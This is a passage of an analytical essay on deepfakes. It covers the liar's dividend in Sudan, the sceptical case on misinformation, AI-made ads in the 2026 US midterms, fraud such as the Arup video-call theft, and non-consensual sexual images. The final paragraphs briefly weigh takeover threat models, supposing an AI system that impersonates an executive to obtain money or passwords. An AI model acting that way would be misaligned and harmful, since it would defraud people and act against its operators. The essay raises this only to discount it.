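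The clearest figures come from Sudan. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how supporters of the Sudanese army spread the story that Hmedti, who leads the opposing Rapid Support Forces, had died early in the war. They dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated, or as showing a double or a robot. Well-known politicians backed these claims, although deepfake detection did not support them. The Sudanese outlet Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hmedti after his supposed death. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

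Wishful thinking explains part of this. A third of a larger group in the same survey said the news of his death had made them happy. Rumours about dead leaders are much older than AI, so some people would have doubted the footage anyway. Still, nearly half of the viewers did not accept genuine video of one of the most important men in the country, and AI gave them a reason to doubt it that an earlier generation did not have.

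In court, a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned his voice. Prosecutors may then have to spend months on expert analysis to answer a claim he made in seconds.

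### The case that fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical argument in their 2023 article *Misinformation reloaded?* They considered whether generative AI might make misinformation worse by producing more of it, making it more convincing, or tailoring it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, so demand limits its effect. Most people see little of it, and a small group who distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views consume most of it. If someone in that group spends an hour a day on false stories, a tenfold increase in supply does not make them spend longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites older research that similarly found exposure to fake news was concentrated among people who were already persuaded.

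On the quality of fakes, Simon and his co-authors point out that propagandists have had photo-editing software for decades and often do not bother to use it, because a real picture with a false caption is usually good enough. They also argue that evidence for the power of personalised messages is limited, and that these messages still have to reach people and hold their attention.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this view on the elections of 2024. They examined 78 deepfakes from *Wired* magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive half without AI at modest cost, by hiring an actor or an editor. They concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI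 problem.

The demand argument explains well why the predicted flood of deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. It applies less well when people do not choose what they see or hear. New Hampshire voters did not seek out a fake call from President Biden, and television viewers do not seek out attack ads. Demand may also increase the liar's dividend, because supporters of a disgraced politician want a reason to keep supporting him.

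*Wired* could collect only fakes that somebody had noticed, so its 78 cases probably omit the best ones and those sent in private messages. The cost of hiring an actor, a few hundred dollars, would also deter a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, though not a national campaign.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test because the tools were better and campaigns used them openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of advertisements that campaigns made or enhanced with AI.

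Its May update, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million of spending on them, roughly 1% of what congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising by then. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 advertisements and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. The estimate after the election was $187 million. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, implying a 2024 total of only about $60,000.

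The researchers say their counts are too low. They look for news reports, advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and visible signs of AI, so they could miss an advertisement with one subtle, unlabelled alteration. Such advertisements are also the type most likely to deceive voters.

Most of the spending did not pay for deception in any ordinary sense. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report, describes a Michigan advertisement showing Democratic politicians in Greek armour hiding inside a Trojan horse. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported during the primaries that Texas candidates used AI to mock opponents and dramatise attacks. One advertisement showed the Republican senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett.

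The advertisements about Talarico came closer to deepfakes in the usual sense. PolitiFact examined six from the group Citizens for Sanity that mocked him with AI-made scenes. In one, a lifelike Talarico seems to declare that Jesus was a radical feminist. A viewer who knew his politics might have recognised the parody, but one who had never heard him speak might not. Texas had no general rule requiring labels on such material, because a 2025 bill to require them did not become law. About 30 states have some law on deepfakes in campaign advertising, according to NHPR, but not all require disclaimers.

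Talarico won. More than 90% of spending on AI-made advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's headline says the advertisements did not sway voters, but the article relies on the opinions of strategists and a few voters. One strategist thought the advertisements were too absurd to work, and another could not remember any. They may well be right, but nobody in the article measured the effect.

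The Texas Senate race shows how little election results reveal about whether AI-made attack advertisements work. Paxton's side used them in both the primary, where he beat Cornyn, and the general election, where he lost to Talarico. A better test would show an advertisement to randomly chosen voters and compare them with voters who had not seen it.

Some reactions bear on the claim that people stop caring. A programmer in Dallas told NPR that he had noticed the AI advertisements because they were so clearly fake, but he could not recall their message. A Republican strategist valued them for illustrating themes that the campaign wanted to reinforce, for example by showing an opponent dancing with someone unpopular. Whether the dance took place is unimportant to the advertisement's purpose, as it would be in a political cartoon, but a cartoon does not look like news footage.

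Many Americans still worry about deepfakes, though. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, 61% were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. This suggests that many people think fakes are common enough to matter, and that belief makes it easier to deny a real recording. The survey does not show whether deepfakes did affect the election.

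### Why an election cannot measure a loss of trust

An election result counts votes for candidates, so it doesn't measure whether voters still believe real videos. If deepfakes made two million voters distrust every political video, and those voters were evenly divided between the parties, the margin would not change, but the voters would have lost a way to find out what their politicians had done.

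Even if losing trust in real footage favoured one party, the effect on elections could be too small to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this trust falls by one percentage point a year, and that each lost point shifts the vote by a tenth of a point towards one party. Between two elections two years apart, the vote would shift by 0.2 points. The economy and the choice of candidates regularly move votes by several points, so no analyst could isolate so small a change. Over 20 years, though, trust would fall by 20 points.

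Researchers could detect a slow decline only by showing similar people the same real and fake clips year after year. Müller and Choong's online game comes closest, but its real voices came from different collections in 2021 and 2026. The experiments on belief have the same weakness as the evidence from elections, because nearly all measured opinions within minutes. Hameleers and his colleagues followed people for a week and found that most of the damage had faded, but their participants had seen a single fake once or twice, while voters may see new ones every week.

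There is good evidence that fakes leave people unsure and that politicians can benefit from calling written reports fake. Evidence that whole populations are losing their belief in real recordings is still limited outside places like Sudan, where a war had already divided people over what to believe. The calm elections of 2024 and 2026 do not prove that trust is intact, but it would also be wrong to assume a hidden decline because nobody has ruled it out.

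### Fraud and sexual images

Some deepfakes do serious harm without affecting public opinion. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) argues that synthetic media has uses far beyond simple disinformation, and that focusing on disinformation can hide other threats.

A fraudster needs to deceive only one person at the right moment. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police said the employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

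Most frauds are smaller and rely on volume. If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *q* and brings in *G* when it does, the fraud pays whenever

*q* × *G* > *c*

A fraudster who spends $5 on each attempt with a cloned voice and takes $5,000 from each victim (invented figures) breaks even if one person in 1,000 falls for it. AI makes each attempt cheaper, which lowers the success rate the fraudster needs. So a low average success rate in a laboratory test would not show that cloned voices are harmless.

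Official figures on deepfake fraud are scarce. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, but that total covers every kind of online crime. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, but it gave no total for losses. An accurate total may be impossible, because victims often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was a clone or a good mimic.

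Ching and colleagues explain that sexual images made without consent can humiliate their victims and damage their reputations even when everyone knows the images are fake. The experiments with Pelosi and John Carter help explain this, since viewers in both kept thinking worse of someone in a video that they knew or suspected was fake. Labeling the images "AI-generated" is therefore a poor remedy. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, instead makes it a crime to publish them and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

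People have used deepfakes to make pornography without consent for as long as deepfakes have existed. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography of this kind. For sexual images of children, the closest thing to an official count comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to the center, and the reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The center is counting reports rather than victims, and some of the rise may have come from companies looking harder, but there would still be thousands of cases even if the count were much too high.

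The sceptics' arguments about elections barely apply to these harms. A fake can harm a victim who did nothing to create the demand for it, and a fraudster can succeed even if few people believe him. The low price of AI matters more here than in politics, because a schoolboy who could never have hired a video editor can now make a convincing image of a classmate at home.

### What deepfakes add to the argument from failure

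Deepfakes show that AI can do harm without being intelligent. A voice cloner does not understand the words it produces, but the employee in Hong Kong was still deceived. Premise 3 is false for fraud and sexual abuse, because these harms do not require the abilities that the critics say AI lacks.

Deepfakes are weaker evidence of society-wide disruption, because studies of public belief have mostly found small or short-lived effects. A critic can fairly say that the predicted collapse of shared truth has not happened, but not that deepfakes are harmless. Warnings of such a collapse depend on a forecast about better fakes and slower changes in trust, much as warnings of takeover depend on a forecast about better agents.

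Deepfakes lend little support to claims of takeover. An AI system trying to get money or passwords could impersonate an executive, as the fraudsters did with Arup. Convincing fakes would therefore remove one obstacle, but persuasion is only one of several ways to get access, and a face generator cannot plan for weeks or recover when people fight back. People chose the targets of the fakes in Hong Kong and Texas and collected the benefits. The danger of deepfakes gives a critic no reason to think that AI will act against its operators. Judging that question requires evidence about agents.
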